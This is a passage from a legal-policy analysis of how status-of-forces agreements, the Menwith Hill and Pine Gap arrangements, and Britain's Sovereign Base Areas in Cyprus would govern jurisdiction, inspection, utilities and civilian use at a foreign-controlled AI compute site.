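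Under the revised Article 53, German law applies to a force's use of its accommodation unless an international agreement provides otherwise. The main exception is for internal matters "which have no foreseeable effect" on third parties, neighbouring communities or the general public. This exception is clear enough for most military housekeeping, such as arranging a barracks guard rota.

Training an AI model is much harder to classify. The controlling state could argue that running software inside a locked building is an internal matter. The host could reply that a model capable of helping someone attack a power grid obviously affects the public, even if it never leaves the building. The German text requires the two sides to consult when they disagree, but it provides no test for this question. An agreement for a compute site would need to specify whether the host's AI law applies to what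 the machines do as well as to the building that houses them.

The supplement is more helpful on ordinary regulation. The protocol requires the two sides to cooperate on subjects including fire precautions, industrial safety, electricity, water, drainage and environmental protection. If German law requires a permit, for instance for a bank of diesel generators, German authorities apply for it on the force's behalf. The force must comply strictly with the decision, but Germany may not enforce it.

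German officials can enter after giving notice, and the force must admit them immediately in an emergency. But all access is subject to military security, in particular "the inviolability of classified areas, equipment and documents". If the controlling state classified its server halls, German inspectors might see little more than the generators and cooling plant. Firefighters could also be kept out of the halls, since the restriction has no exception for emergencies. Disagreements go to higher authorities, which would take too long during a fire.

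#### The Philippines: the host keeps the land and the buildings

The Philippine constitution bars foreign military bases except under a treaty that the Senate has concurred in. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on the Enhanced Defense Cooperation Agreement* argues that the agreed locations are not foreign bases because they do not involve extraterritoriality, exclusive use or foreign ownership. The agreement supports the point about ownership, since permanent buildings become Philippine property as soon as American forces finish them, although the Americans may use them until they no longer need them.

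American forces and their contractors, however, keep title to their equipment, movable property and relocatable structures. A data centre assembled from shipping containers might therefore remain American property. Even in a permanent building, the chips and servers would remain American property.

The access clause is the most generous of the three. Philippine authorities may enter the entire area, although the two governments must agree on procedures and take account of operational security. But American forces control access to the equipment they store there and may remove it from the country at any time. A Philippine inspector could therefore walk up to a server rack without having the right to open it or find out what it is running.

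The two governments can settle disputes under the agreement only by consulting each other, unless both agree to take one to a court, an arbitrator or another third party. If the Americans kept refusing to let the inspector into a server hall, the Philippine government's only remedies under the text would be to complain or, after the first ten years, to end the whole agreement on a year's notice.

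### What can a host see inside a listening station?

RAF Menwith Hill in northern England and Pine Gap in central Australia are the nearest military cases to a compute site. Both are American signals-intelligence stations on allied land, and they matter because of the information they collect and process. Someone outside the fence can count the satellite dishes but cannot tell whose messages they pick up. It is similarly hard to tell from outside what a compute site is doing, because the same servers can train a weather model or a cyberweapon.

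#### Menwith Hill

Menwith Hill is mainly an American site, used by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Hanley (1993), a British defence minister, listed it among the American bases in England. He told Parliament that the NATO SOFA and Britain's Visiting Forces Act 1952, which puts the SOFA into British law, applied to all American visiting forces in the country. *Be part of the special relationship* (2021), published by DIO, which manages Britain's military property, says the Americans are present at the British government's invitation.

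Those public documents are only part of the arrangement. In *USA*, a written answer to Parliament, Carns (2026) added a 1973 cost-sharing agreement and said that classified agreements "also apply in some areas". The UK government's *USVF Agreements List* (2015) includes side agreements on Ministry of Defence policing, health and safety law, and criminal investigations.

Campaigners dispute how much control Britain has in practice. MHAC, which campaigns for more accountability at Menwith Hill, says that the British defence secretary holds the land while the American authorities own all the buildings. It also says that an American commander is in "firm control" and that American commanders decide who may enter the bases. CND (2019), a British campaign against nuclear weapons, stresses that the forces operate with the host's consent under the SOFA. Both descriptions can be true, since a government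 can consent to a base and still let someone else run it day to day. In *USA*, another ministerial answer, Coaker (2026) said that American visiting forces "operate" eleven RAF bases in Britain.

British police still have a role at US bases in the UK. Tahir (2026), in *Two arrested inside US airbase in UK as counter-terror police investigate*, reported that two Latvian men had been detained on suspicion of trespassing. But police can investigate an intruder without knowing what a base's computers are doing.

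Members of Parliament have been trying for decades to find out what rules govern American bases in Britain. In 1980 one asked how many documents set the terms for American forces there and how many Parliament had received. Pattie (1980), the minister who replied, named the published treaties and distinguished them from the more specific arrangements for using bases. In 2015 another MP asked whether the government would ensure that nobody illegally monitored private communications from American bases. Mordaunt (2015), in *USA*, answered in one sentence that activities there followed both British and American law.

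Ministers have also said that Menwith Hill operates with the British government's full knowledge and consent, and staff from GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, work there. That may well be accurate, but Parliament and the public have no way to check it. A private member's bill, the *United States Military and Security Operations (Oversight) Bill*, would subject American use of British bases to oversight by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material.

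#### Pine Gap

Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, controls American intelligence satellites and processes the signals they collect. Australia and the United States signed a separate agreement for it in 1966. Australia kept the land, and the two countries describe the station as a joint facility. An American heads it, with an Australian deputy.

The original agreement named a Pentagon research agency as the American partner, but the CIA ran the station, as Australians learned from the press in 1975. In 1973, the United States had used its naval communication station at North West Cape, in Western Australia, during a worldwide military alert without first telling the Australian government. Australia negotiated a joint role at North West Cape in 1974. According to notes on the agreement from Sophia University (2019), the governments changed the agreement's title again in 1992 as a step towards making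 the station Australian.

Australia now says that Pine Gap operates with its "full knowledge and concurrence". Stephen Smith, then the defence minister, told parliament in 2013 that "full knowledge" meant Australia had a detailed understanding of the capabilities and activities on its territory. He said "concurrence" meant Australia approved a capability's presence in the country, but not necessarily every activity or task.

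The distinction would matter a great deal at a compute site, because a host could agree to 100,000 chips and know exactly how they worked without approving, or even hearing about, each model that the controlling state trained on them. Posting host engineers at the site, as Australia and Britain have posted staff at the listening stations, would probably reveal more than occasional visits. But it would help only if the engineers could see the schedule of training runs and were free to report what they saw to their own government.

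### What do the agreements leave out?

None of these agreements mentions model weights, and none has rules designed for large amounts of stored data. Article 40 of Germany's supplement comes closest, protecting a force's archives, documents and property from search, seizure and censorship by German authorities. A visiting force's own weights would probably count as its property, and perhaps as documents too. An AI company would have a much weaker claim to protection for its weights, even if they were stored on the same server.

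Under Japan's SOFA, Japanese officials would normally need American consent to search a company's servers on an American base. But if a Japanese court seeks to seize private movable property there to satisfy a judgment, the American authorities must hand it over on request unless the US armed forces are using it. A company that owed money in Japan could therefore lose servers rented to commercial customers but keep those rented to the military. The agreement does not address a server used for both, or whether the court could keep the weights stored on it.

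The Philippine agreement confirms that contractors own the equipment they bring for American forces, but it promises to prevent seizure only of "United States property" and to protect only "official United States information". A company's trade secrets do not clearly fit either description. Some later data-embassy treaties make the stored data itself inviolable, but these military agreements do not.

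The agreements also treat leaving a base as a matter of land, buildings and equipment. Japan pays nothing for buildings the Americans leave behind, Germany reimburses the agreed remaining value of improvements that the sending state paid for, and American forces may take their stored equipment out of the Philippines. A controlling state could remove every server from a compute site and still leave a copy of the weights on a host engineer's drive. No clause in these texts would require the host to look for the copy or delete it.

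## How did Britain keep its base areas in Cyprus outside the new republic?

Under the agreements described so far, the host remains sovereign even where foreign troops guard the entrance. The Republic of Cyprus, however, never had sovereignty over the SBAs.

### How did the land stay British?

British rule in Cyprus began in 1878, when the Ottoman Empire kept sovereignty over the island but let Britain occupy and administer it in return for a promise of defence against Russia. When the Ottomans entered the First World War on the German side, Britain annexed Cyprus, and Turkey recognised the annexation in 1923. The UK Supreme Court recounted this history in *R (Bashir and others) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2018), a case about refugees living in the base areas.

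Britain kept its two base areas through a statute and a treaty. In July 1960 its parliament passed the Cyprus Act, which provided for a republic covering the whole island except those areas. On August 16, Britain, Greece, Turkey and Cyprus signed the *Treaty concerning the Establishment of the Republic of Cyprus* (1960), whose first article also excludes them from the republic's territory. None of the treaty's twelve articles sets an end date for British sovereignty over the areas or lets Cyprus end it by giving notice.

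A commission of British and Cypriot officials then had nine months to mark the boundaries on the ground. Either government could ask an independent expert to settle a disagreement about the maps. Cyprus also agreed not to claim certain waters off the two areas as its territorial sea.

Most of the land in the two areas is not military. Private owners hold and farm 60% of it, the British Ministry of Defence owns 20%, and the other 20% is Crown land. The World Factbook, the CIA's reference work, puts the areas' 2020 population at about 18,195, of whom 11,000 were Cypriots and the rest were British service members, contract staff and dependents.

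These figures show how sovereignty differs from ownership. A Cypriot farmer can own a field in Akrotiri, but the field is still British territory. A foreign company that buys land in the republic for a data centre owns the land but gains no sovereignty over it.

### Could Britain give the areas to someone else?

On the day of the treaty, Britain and Cyprus also exchanged notes about the areas' future. Britain wrote that it did not intend to give up its "sovereignty or effective control" over them, and that the question of ceding them therefore did not arise. Archbishop Makarios and Fazil Küçük, the republic's president and vice-president, replied that Cyprus would not demand that Britain cede them. They added that if Britain's military needs changed and it decided to give up all or part of the areas, that land would go to Cyprus. Britain wrote back that it fully agreed.

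Britain therefore cannot sell Akrotiri to the United States or hand Dhekelia to Turkey without breaking this understanding. The reference to "effective control" could also affect how Britain hosts a coalition's compute site in either area. Britain could presumably let allied engineers work in a building run by British forces. But if it gave the coalition the final say over who entered and what the machines did, Cyprus could argue that Britain had given up effective control of that plot and had to transfer it to the republic.

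The British government still considers the base areas "fully sovereign UK territory", as the defence minister Al Carns put it in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cyprus* (2026). Some Cypriots disagree. The Cyprus Mail commentary *We need bases in Cyprus not their sovereignty* (2026) describes British sovereignty there as a special colonial kind that exists for military purposes. In Politis' *The ‘Sovereign’ British Bases and the Limits of Their Sovereignty*, a Cypriot diplomat similarly argues that this sovereignty is neither absolute nor independent of the republic.

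### Who settles disputes about the treaty?

Article 10 of the treaty sets out how the parties must resolve disagreements about its meaning. If a disagreement concerns Britain's military requirements or the status of forces, the British military authorities first try to settle it with a joint headquarters of Cyprus, Greece and Turkey. Diplomats negotiate to settle other disagreements.

If negotiation fails, the question goes to a tribunal for a final decision. Each of the four governments nominates one member, and the president of the International Court of Justice nominates an independent chairman. If the president is a citizen of one of the four countries or of a British colony, the court's vice-president or the next senior judge nominates the chairman instead.

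The treaty provides for a binding decision in a dispute, which gives Cyprus a stronger remedy than the Philippines has under its agreement with the United States. That agreement requires only consultation unless both sides agree to go further. If Britain filled a building in the republic with AI servers and Cyprus argued that the treaty did not allow this, Britain could not end the dispute by refusing to discuss it.

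The procedure also has weaknesses. Greece and Turkey each have a seat on the tribunal even if the dispute is only between Britain and Cyprus. Article 10 has no voting rule and no remedy if a government refuses to nominate its member. The procedure relies on military cooperation between Cyprus, Greece and Turkey, and Turkey invaded the island in 1974.

The tribunal might also be unable to rule on the notes about giving up the areas, because Article 11 makes the annexes part of the treaty but does not mention the notes. If Britain gave a coalition control of part of Akrotiri, it could argue that the tribunal had no power to decide whether that land should go to Cyprus.

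### What rights does Britain have in the rest of Cyprus?

The treaty also gives Britain rights in the republic itself. Some apply only at retained sites, which Britain may use and control without sovereignty. Annex C, a SOFA, covers British forces anywhere in the republic.

| | SBAs | Retained sites | Elsewhere in the republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign state | Britain | Cyprus | Cyprus |
| British authority | Full power to govern | "Complete control" within the site | Only the rights listed in the treaty |
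| Policing | SBA Police, alongside military police | British forces | Cypriot police |
| Criminal cases against British forces | British courts-martial and SBA courts | Shared under Annex C, with a special rule for sites | Shared under Annex C |

#### The retained sites

The treaty listed ten locations that Britain could keep using, including Mount Olympus, Cape Greco and the airfield at Nicosia. It listed another ten that Britain had to leave as soon as practicable. Britain may use these places "without restriction or interference" and may keep out anyone it has not authorised. Cypriot officials on duty need British consent to enter, but Britain may not withhold it unreasonably.

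British forces have the sole right to police the sites. But if they arrest someone Britain has no right to try or hold, they must immediately hand that person over to Cyprus. A local burglar caught in a server hall, for example, would go before a Cypriot court.

Britain can also obtain further small sites that it considers "technically necessary" for its bases. It has to consult Cyprus first but does not need its consent. This would be a remarkable power for a compute operator. Britain's power is limited, though, because Cyprus does not have to arrange for it to occupy the new land until the two governments agree on any compensation or rent.

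These terms would give the controlling state almost as much practical control over a compute site as sovereignty would. It could manage entry and guard the building while the host kept the land. But Britain has the right to occupy a retained site only as long as it needs the site for the treaty's purposes, a condition that does not apply to its sovereignty over the SBAs.

#### How Annex C divides jurisdiction

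Under Annex C, Cyprus is the receiving state when British forces are in the republic, and Britain is the receiving state when Cypriot, Greek or Turkish forces are in the SBAs. Section 8 of the annex keeps the NATO SOFA's basic division between exclusive and concurrent jurisdiction, including the sending state's primary right over acts done in the performance of official duty.

The *Treaty concerning the Establishment of the Republic of Cyprus* favours the sending state more than the NATO text does in several ways. Most importantly, it also gives the sending state the primary right to exercise jurisdiction over offences "committed solely within the Sites". The sending state's primary right covers accused dependents as well as members of the force and civilian component.

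The rule for sites could change who prosecutes a theft of model weights. Suppose a British technician in the civilian component copies a private company's weights at a retained site. Under the NATO rules, Cyprus would probably have the primary right to prosecute because the company is also a victim. Under Annex C, Britain would have that right if the technician was subject to its military courts, because the whole offence took place inside the site. If the technician then sold the weights to a buyer in Nicosia, Cyprus could argue that the offence was no longer "solely" within the site.

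The custody rule also differs from NATO's. If Cyprus is going to try a member of the British force or its civilian component, or a dependent, Britain may take custody of the suspect until the trial but must bring them to court when required. Under the NATO rule, the sending state's right to hold a suspect ends when the host brings charges.

Annex C also covers more civilians than the NATO agreement, which excludes civilian employees from non-NATO countries. Annex C excludes only stateless people and the receiving state's nationals and residents, so an Indian chip specialist employed by the British force could qualify. Another clause of the treaty gives anyone except Cypriot citizens the same rights as members of the force if they perform official duties on the island with the British commander's authority. This might cover a company's engineer, but Britain would still need a law allowing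 its military courts to try her.

#### Who pays for damage

Damage claims follow a different procedure from NATO's when Britain is the only sending state involved. A Cypriot official investigates the claim and makes a recommendation, but the British authorities decide how much to offer. If the victim accepts, Cyprus pays and Britain reimburses the full amount. If not, the victim can go to an arbitrator. The arbitrator must be a Cypriot national who holds or has held high judicial office.

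Cyprus can switch to NATO-style cost-sharing, which would cost it more but let its own authorities and courts decide claims. A host with a compute site might face the same choice between recovering the full cost of claims and deciding them itself.

### How does Britain govern the areas?

The Administrator, who heads the government of the SBAs, also commands British forces in Cyprus, according to the Sovereign Base Areas Administration, the areas' civil government. The Administrator has the executive and legislative authority of a governor of a British overseas territory. A civilian Chief Officer runs the government day to day, and each area has an office headed by a Cypriot.

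#### Whose law applies?

In August 1960, the SBAs kept the laws of the colony of Cyprus. The Administrator changes them by issuing ordinances. Some British laws also apply, mainly those on foreign affairs, such as laws enforcing United Nations sanctions.

Britain committed to keep the laws for Cypriots in the base areas close to the republic's in a declaration issued with the treaty, and ministers still cite it. In February 2026 Carns told Parliament that a 2025 immigration ordinance had closed gaps while keeping the areas aligned with the republic, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament.

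Britain's commitment to align the base areas' laws with Cyprus's does not give Cyprus a veto. It covers laws for the Cypriot population and is subject to Britain's military and security needs. If Cyprus required a licence for large training runs, the Administrator might copy the law for local businesses but would have a good argument for exempting a military server hall.

The Administrator can also make laws that affect the administration's own employees. Landmark Chambers' *Senior Judges’ Court of the Sovereign Base Areas in Cyprus* describes a 2012 ordinance that froze the pay of Cypriots who worked for the Administrator and the British forces. Employees challenged their pay reductions in the areas' own court and lost.

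#### Whose courts and police?

The Resident Judge, a British judge based at Episkopi in Akrotiri, hears civil and criminal cases. Appeals go to the Senior Judges' Court, whose members normally work in Britain and travel to Cyprus when needed. The final court of appeal is the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London.

These courts try everyone in the areas, including British soldiers, for ordinary crimes, while courts-martial deal with military discipline. A sending state could not try the local cleaner described earlier who stole model weights, but Britain could if the theft took place in the SBAs, because they are British territory.

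Cypriot courts can still hear some cases from the base areas. The Sovereign Base Areas Administration's *Court* explains that, with some exceptions, a defendant may be able to choose a trial in the republic if neither the defendant nor the complainant is among the British personnel. A cleaner accused of stealing from a Cypriot cloud company might therefore have that choice. Britain's 1960 declaration also promised arrangements for the republic's courts to hear civil cases where all parties are Cypriot.

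All but four of the 241 police officers are also Greek or Turkish Cypriots, according to the Sovereign Base Areas Administration's *SBA Police Service*. They work under SBA law and have authority inside the military bases as well as in the villages. The British military police share responsibility for military offences by service personnel.

Some residents still object to the arrangement. Business Recorder reported on a Cypriot who faced a possible two-year prison sentence in the SBA court for driving while disqualified. A community councillor in the village of Akrotiri told the reporter that many people saw the system as "remnants of the colonies".

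#### Why Cyprus does much of the work

Britain has sovereignty over the areas but leaves much of their government to Cyprus. The republic's officials use powers delegated by Britain to provide schools, health care and welfare for Cypriots living there, who vote in the republic's elections and pay its taxes. In evidence to the UK Supreme Court, an SBA official said that only "inconspicuous pillars" marked the border and that the areas lacked the resources for a normal civilian government.

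A controlling state could avoid most of this work by choosing a small site with no residents, but it would still need a police force, a criminal code and a court to govern the site without the host. Under a SOFA, it would need fewer laws and institutions of its own because the host's ordinary ones remain in place.

### What happened when Cyprus joined the EU?

The land boundary became more complicated when Cyprus joined the European Union in May 2004. Britain was also a member then, but neither government wanted EU law to apply fully in the SBAs. A British minister told the House of Lords that the areas would stay outside the EU, with adjustments to let Cypriots there benefit from their country's membership (Hansard, 2003).

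Under EUR-Lex's *Protocol No 3 on the Sovereign Base Areas* (2003), the EU's founding treaty applied in the areas only where the protocol required it. But the areas joined the EU's customs territory and had to follow its rules on indirect taxes, agriculture and exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. British sovereignty did not exempt the areas from EU trade rules, and such rules could matter a great deal to a compute site that imports and exports advanced chips.

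Brexit created the opposite problem, because Britain left the EU and Cyprus stayed. The *Protocol relating to the Sovereign Base Areas*, part of Britain's withdrawal agreement, keeps the SBAs in the EU's customs territory. Britain entrusts Cyprus with enforcing much of the relevant EU law there, including the rules on indirect taxes, farming and most goods.

The protocol treats military and civilian traffic differently:

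- **Goods.** Equipment for official or military purposes may arrive through a British port or airport in the SBAs, where British officials handle customs. Other goods must come through the republic and Cypriot customs. A server for a military system could therefore land directly at Akrotiri, but one for a commercial cloud service could not.
- **People.** To enter the SBAs directly from abroad, British and other non-EU nationals generally need to be doing defence-related work or be related to someone who is. A commercial engineer would normally have to enter through the republic. There are no checks on people crossing between the republic and the SBAs.

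EU rules could also affect what a company does inside a data centre in the SBAs. The protocol applies EU law on goods there, including measures adopted under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The EU's AI Act rests partly on that article, so Cyprus might argue that it had a duty to enforce the act against the company. The company could reply that an AI model is not a "good". The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

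Each protocol states that it is not a precedent for other territories. The Brexit protocol also does not change the positions of Britain and Cyprus on Articles 1 and 2 of the 1960 treaty, which deal with sovereignty and British rights. This allowed them to agree on customs and taxes without settling their disagreement about the status of the bases.

### Which international treaties apply inside?

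British sovereignty did not settle which treaties applied in the SBAs, as the experience of one group of refugees showed. In October 1998, their ship from Lebanon to Italy ran into trouble off Cyprus, and British military helicopters took 75 passengers to Akrotiri. The SBA authorities recognised some of them as refugees and housed them in disused military buildings in Dhekelia, where inspectors later found asbestos. Some of the families were still there almost 20 years later.

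Six of the refugees argued that the 1951 Refugee Convention entitled them to settle in Britain. The British government had extended the convention to the colony of Cyprus in 1956, but it argued that the SBAs were new entities created in 1960 and that it had never extended the convention to them. The SBAs' own appeal court had held in 2011 that the convention did not apply there. The High Court in London reached the same conclusion in 2016, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2017.

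In July 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that the convention did apply. The judges reasoned that Britain had kept part of its existing territory, and that losing the rest of the island "did not alter the status of the 3% that it retained". The Foreign Office had taken much the same position when it told other governments that older treaties on legal assistance still covered the areas.

A precedent supported the government's position. In 1965 Britain had taken islands from Mauritius and the Seychelles, then both colonies, to create the British Indian Ocean Territory. The House of Lords later held that the European Convention on Human Rights did not apply there, even though Britain had extended it to Mauritius in 1953. The Supreme Court said the Cyprus case was different because Britain had created a new colony in the Indian Ocean but had not changed the status of the land it kept in Cyprus.

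The refugees won only in part. The judges held that the convention treated a country's overseas territories as separate units, so it gave the refugees rights in the SBAs but no automatic right to move to Britain. They also approved a 2003 agreement under which Cyprus would support later refugees at British expense. They asked for more arguments on whether Britain could rely on a similar but informal arrangement for the families who had arrived in 1998. Doughty Street Chambers' *Katie O'Byrne acts for AIRE Centre* reports that these families eventually received indefinite leave to enter Britain.

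The case suggests that the treaties that apply at a compute site depend partly on how the state created the special area. A state's existing obligations probably continue on land it already governs and keeps, but some may lapse if it assembles a new territory from other colonies. However, this was a British court's interpretation of international law, and an international tribunal could disagree.

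Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a new treaty normally binds a state throughout its territory, but the parties can agree otherwise. Many treaties have let governments decide whether to include their overseas territories.

Suppose Britain and Cyprus both joined a treaty limiting large clusters of AI chips, and the treaty let Britain exclude the SBAs. A cluster at Akrotiri would fall outside both countries' commitments, because the base is not part of Cyprus's territory. The drafters could prevent this by naming the SBAs as covered territory or by barring governments from excluding any territory. They would also have to decide which government should report chips at a retained site, where Cyprus is sovereign but Britain controls the building.

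## What did the Cyprus treaty say about power, water, cables and civilian use?

Britain kept two base areas in Cyprus, but the Dhekelia power station that would supply them was to stand on the republic's territory. A minister told the House of Commons that the station would be an enclave of separate territory, with special arrangements for access (Hansard, 1960). The *Treaty concerning the Establishment of the Republic of Cyprus* therefore had to cover what would happen if the station failed.

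### What does the power-station clause cover?

Section 4 of Annex A to the *Treaty concerning the Establishment of the Republic of Cyprus* lets Britain bring in its own workers and equipment if the station cannot provide "adequate supplies" to British users because of an "absence or insufficiency of staff, labour or equipment". Britain may do this only while the shortfall lasts. It must consult Cyprus first, except in urgent cases, when it only has to notify Cyprus.

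The clearest example is a strike by the station's operators, in which case Britain could send military engineers to run the turbines. A worn-out turbine would probably count too, since the station would lack working equipment.

A fuel shortage probably would not qualify, because a station with a full crew and working turbines but no fuel has failed for a reason that is not on the list. Britain could argue that fuel is a kind of equipment, but that would stretch the word beyond its usual meaning.

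A deliberate cut-off also seems to fall outside the clause. If a Cypriot minister ordered the operators to disconnect the bases, the station would still have all its staff and equipment. But Cyprus would probably be breaking other parts of the treaty. Article 2 requires it to cooperate fully to ensure the bases' "effective operation", and Annex B lets British authorities, personnel and contractors use the republic's public utilities on terms no worse than those for other non-governmental users. Britain, however, would have no clear right to send in engineers to reconnect the supply. It would have to negotiate and then go to the treaty's tribunal, which could take months.

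The utilities clause provides for equal treatment, not priority. In a general shortage, Cyprus could cut off utilities to a British compute site for the same hours each day as to hotels in Limassol.

A private cloud company might have no rights under either clause, because "contractors" here means businesses that work for the British authorities under contract, excluding those ordinarily based in Cyprus. A company that served only commercial clients would be an ordinary customer of the Cypriot grid.

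Britain does have one broader power, which is to obtain "additional rights" in the republic that it considers technically necessary for the efficient use of its bases, after consulting Cyprus. It might use this power to demand a dedicated power line. Cyprus could reply that Britain must also have due regard for the interests of the republic and its citizens, including their need for electricity.

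### Where does the power come from now?

The clause names only the Dhekelia station, but the bases depend on a wider grid. RAF Akrotiri gets its electricity from a Cypriot substation at Kolossi, according to DIO's *Powering up RAF Akrotiri* (2018). The Cypriot grid operator installed a new eight-kilometre high-voltage cable between the two. Britain, through DIO, took over the cable's operation and maintenance but does not run the generators that supply it.

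In July 2011, munitions exploded at a Cypriot naval base next to the Vasilikos power station and knocked out more than half of the island's generating capacity, according to MEES, an energy news service. Repairs took two years. British Forces News reported in *Deadly blast in southern Cyprus*, quoted by Fearis, that the British sites at Akrotiri, Episkopi, Dhekelia and Ayios Nikolaos had lost power. Section 4 gave Britain no right to intervene at Vasilikos.

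The Dhekelia station normally runs on 40-year-old steam turbines, according to Cyprus Mail's *Power cuts across Cyprus due to Dhekelia plant fault* (2026). In July 2026 a fault there took a 51-megawatt unit offline and cut power to several parts of the island for 17 minutes. Batteries and diesel generators could keep a compute site running through an outage of that length, but not through a shortage like the one in 2011.

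The grid's small size is a bigger problem. In the week before the 2011 explosion, demand on the island peaked at 863 megawatts, according to Zawya's *Cyprus Drops LNG Regasification Plan Amid Power Crisis*. A 100-megawatt compute site would have added about 12% to that peak, and a one-gigawatt site would have more than doubled it.

Britain might argue that a station unable to supply such a site has insufficient equipment, which would let Britain install its own generators there. Cyprus could reasonably reply that the clause is about a station that "fails", and that a station does not fail just because one customer wants far more electricity than before. Britain could instead build a power station inside one of the SBAs, but it would then have to import the fuel.

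### Who controls the water?

The bases depend less on the republic for water, which some data centres use in large amounts for cooling. An older Cyprus Mail article, *SBA saving water through change in mentality*, reports that Dhekelia got half its drinking water from a desalination unit and Episkopi got most of its supply from its own boreholes. The bases bought the rest from the republic. DIO's *A Sapper goes to Cyprus* (2017) mentions a dam and reservoir that DIO manages and that supply the western base area.

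The treaty lets Britain search for and extract enough water for its needs at the retained sites. Britain may also guard the source at Kissousa, about seven miles north of Episkopi, and the pipeline from there to Akrotiri. These rights give Britain some protection against the kind of pressure Cuba applied in 1964, when it cut off the water to the American base at Guantánamo Bay.

A joint committee keeps shared water sources under review and may recommend limits on how much each side extracts or uses, so that the available water "is fairly distributed". The committee can only make recommendations, and the treaty guarantees neither side a fixed quantity.

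A compute site would strain this arrangement in a dry year. In March 2025 Cyprus was in its third consecutive year of drought and its reservoirs were a quarter full, according to Cyprus Mail's *Water shortages Limassol and Paphos under real threat* (2025). Limassol, the district around Akrotiri, was one of the two districts most at risk of losing supply. An operator there could recycle its cooling water or cool with air, although air cooling generally uses more electricity.

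### Cables, roads and workers

Britain's communications rights are much stronger than its rights to power. Its authorities may "install and operate freely" communications and electronics systems in the republic and use any radio frequencies they consider necessary. They may also lay cables between the two SBAs, the retained sites and other installations. They must follow international radio rules and coordinate with Cyprus through joint committees.

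The treaty gives Britain the right to lay cables between British locations on the island but does not mention links to other countries. Britain could probably still bring an undersea cable ashore directly at Akrotiri or Dhekelia, because Cyprus agreed not to claim certain waters off both areas.

The words "electronics systems" could also cause a dispute. Britain might argue that a hall of AI servers in the republic is an electronics system, so Britain may operate one freely. Cyprus could point out that the rest of the section is about broadcasting, cables, telegrams and post, and argue that the phrase therefore covers equipment such as radar but not a computing business.

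Britain can also require Cyprus to arrange "reasonable control" over construction, traffic, radio and electrical equipment near British installations when Britain considers it necessary for the installations' security or efficient operation. If Britain suspects that someone in Pergamos or Akhyritou, two villages near Dhekelia, has a device that interferes with its equipment, the Cypriot authorities must search for it, and Britain fits a suppressor. A compute site could use the general power to control nearby activity to keep a drone operator or a tall building away from its perimeter.

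Getting chips to the site would be harder to guarantee. British forces may move troops and convoys freely between the bases on the republic's roads, and they have "unobstructed use" of its ports. If a port lacks staff or equipment, Britain may supply its own, much as it may at the power station. But if a Cypriot court detains a lorry carrying British servers, Britain has a right of access to the cargo, with Cypriot officials present if Cyprus asks, but no stated right to drive the lorry away. Politis argues that the bases could not function in practice without moving people and equipment through the republic.

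The treaty also requires Britain and its contractors to employ Cypriots as far as practicable if qualified people are available, although they may bring staff from the British Isles when necessary. A site operator could not reserve every job for British citizens just because it trusted them more, but it could argue that someone without a security clearance was not qualified to work in a server hall.

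### Could Britain use the land for something other than bases?

The 1960 declaration in which Britain said it would keep the SBAs' laws close to the republic's also limited what it would do with the land. Britain said that it intended:

- not to develop the areas "for other than military purposes";
- not to set up or permit civilian commercial or industrial enterprises, except where these were connected with military requirements;
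- not to create customs posts or other frontier barriers between the areas and the republic;
- not to establish commercial or civilian ports and airports, or allow new permanent settlement;
- not to expropriate private property except for military purposes, and then to pay fair compensation.

A defence ministry's server hall for analysing satellite images would fit easily within these terms. So would a company's data centre that worked only for British forces, because it would be connected with military requirements. A fence around the building would not count as a frontier barrier, since people could still cross freely between the SBA and the republic.

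Mixed use is more difficult. Suppose the defence ministry uses a compute site during the day and a contractor rents it to banks at night. Britain could argue that the rent helps pay for a military facility. Cyprus could reply that a hotel, or almost any other business, would qualify on the same reasoning.

A government site for civilian research would fit the treaty worst. If Britain used a cluster at Dhekelia to train a medical model for its health service, the project would not be commercial, but it would not be military either. Calling AI a matter of national security might help justify work on cyber-defence, but it would not help much with a model for reading X-rays.

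### How binding is a declaration of intention?

The wording leaves Britain some room to argue that it made no binding promise. Much of the declaration describes what Britain's "intention" will be. When Britain sent it to Makarios and Küçük, they replied only that they had "taken due note". The tribunal may also lack the power to rule on the declaration, as with the notes about giving up the areas.

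But a state can bind itself by a public promise that nobody formally accepts. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done this by announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. Britain addressed its declaration to a particular government, and wrote in the covering note that it was "determined to stand by" the declaration and wanted "a continuous and lasting system of administration". Britain then registered the notes at the United Nations together with the treaty.

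How both governments later acted also suggests that the declaration is more than a statement of policy. When residents wanted more freedom to develop their land, Britain negotiated changes with Cyprus instead of just announcing a new intention, and the two governments agreed that the rest of the declaration would continue. If Britain built a civilian compute site of its own, Cyprus would have a reasonable legal case, though it might struggle to find a court that could hear it.

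### What changed in 2014?

The UK and Cyprus signed the *Arrangement between the Government of the Republic of Cyprus* (2014) in January 2014. They began to apply it only on 16 May 2022, according to the Press and Information Office's *Joint statement by the UK and Cyprus* (2022). The arrangement opened parts of the SBAs to private businesses. These parts cover 18 square kilometres, about 7% of the SBAs' total area, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cypriots on British bases can now develop properties*.

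Cypriot authorities draw up planning zones and handle most applications, but they need the SBA Administration's consent. The Administration's *Non-Military Development Programme in the Sovereign Base Areas* explains that the Administrator makes the final decision and can reject a project on military or security grounds. Permitted uses include housing, tourism, commerce and "light industrial" development. Businesses need a licence, and the Republic of Cyprus collects their taxes.

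Britain itself is still not allowed to set up a civilian commercial or industrial enterprise in the SBAs unless it is connected with military requirements. A private company may therefore now be able to build something there that the British government is not allowed to build.

| Compute site in an SBA | Under the 1960 declaration | Since the 2014 arrangement took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Military, on British government land | Allowed | Allowed, with no need to follow the planning zones |
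| British government, for civilian research | Apparently ruled out | Apparently still ruled out |
| Private, for commercial customers | Ruled out unless connected with military requirements | Possible with planning permission and a business licence |

Britain might try to get around the limit by letting a private company own a civilian research site and then renting all the site's computing capacity. Cyprus could object that the project was effectively British. Britain's arrangement with Cyprus provides only for negotiation in such a dispute, first in a joint committee and then between the governments.

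A purely commercial site would face obstacles. A building with 100 megawatts of servers and rows of diesel generators may not count as light industry. Cyprus would be responsible for any new public utilities that the planning zones required, so it would have a strong interest in how much power the company wanted. The company would also get no tax advantage over a competitor in the republic, and the Administrator could reject its application for security reasons.

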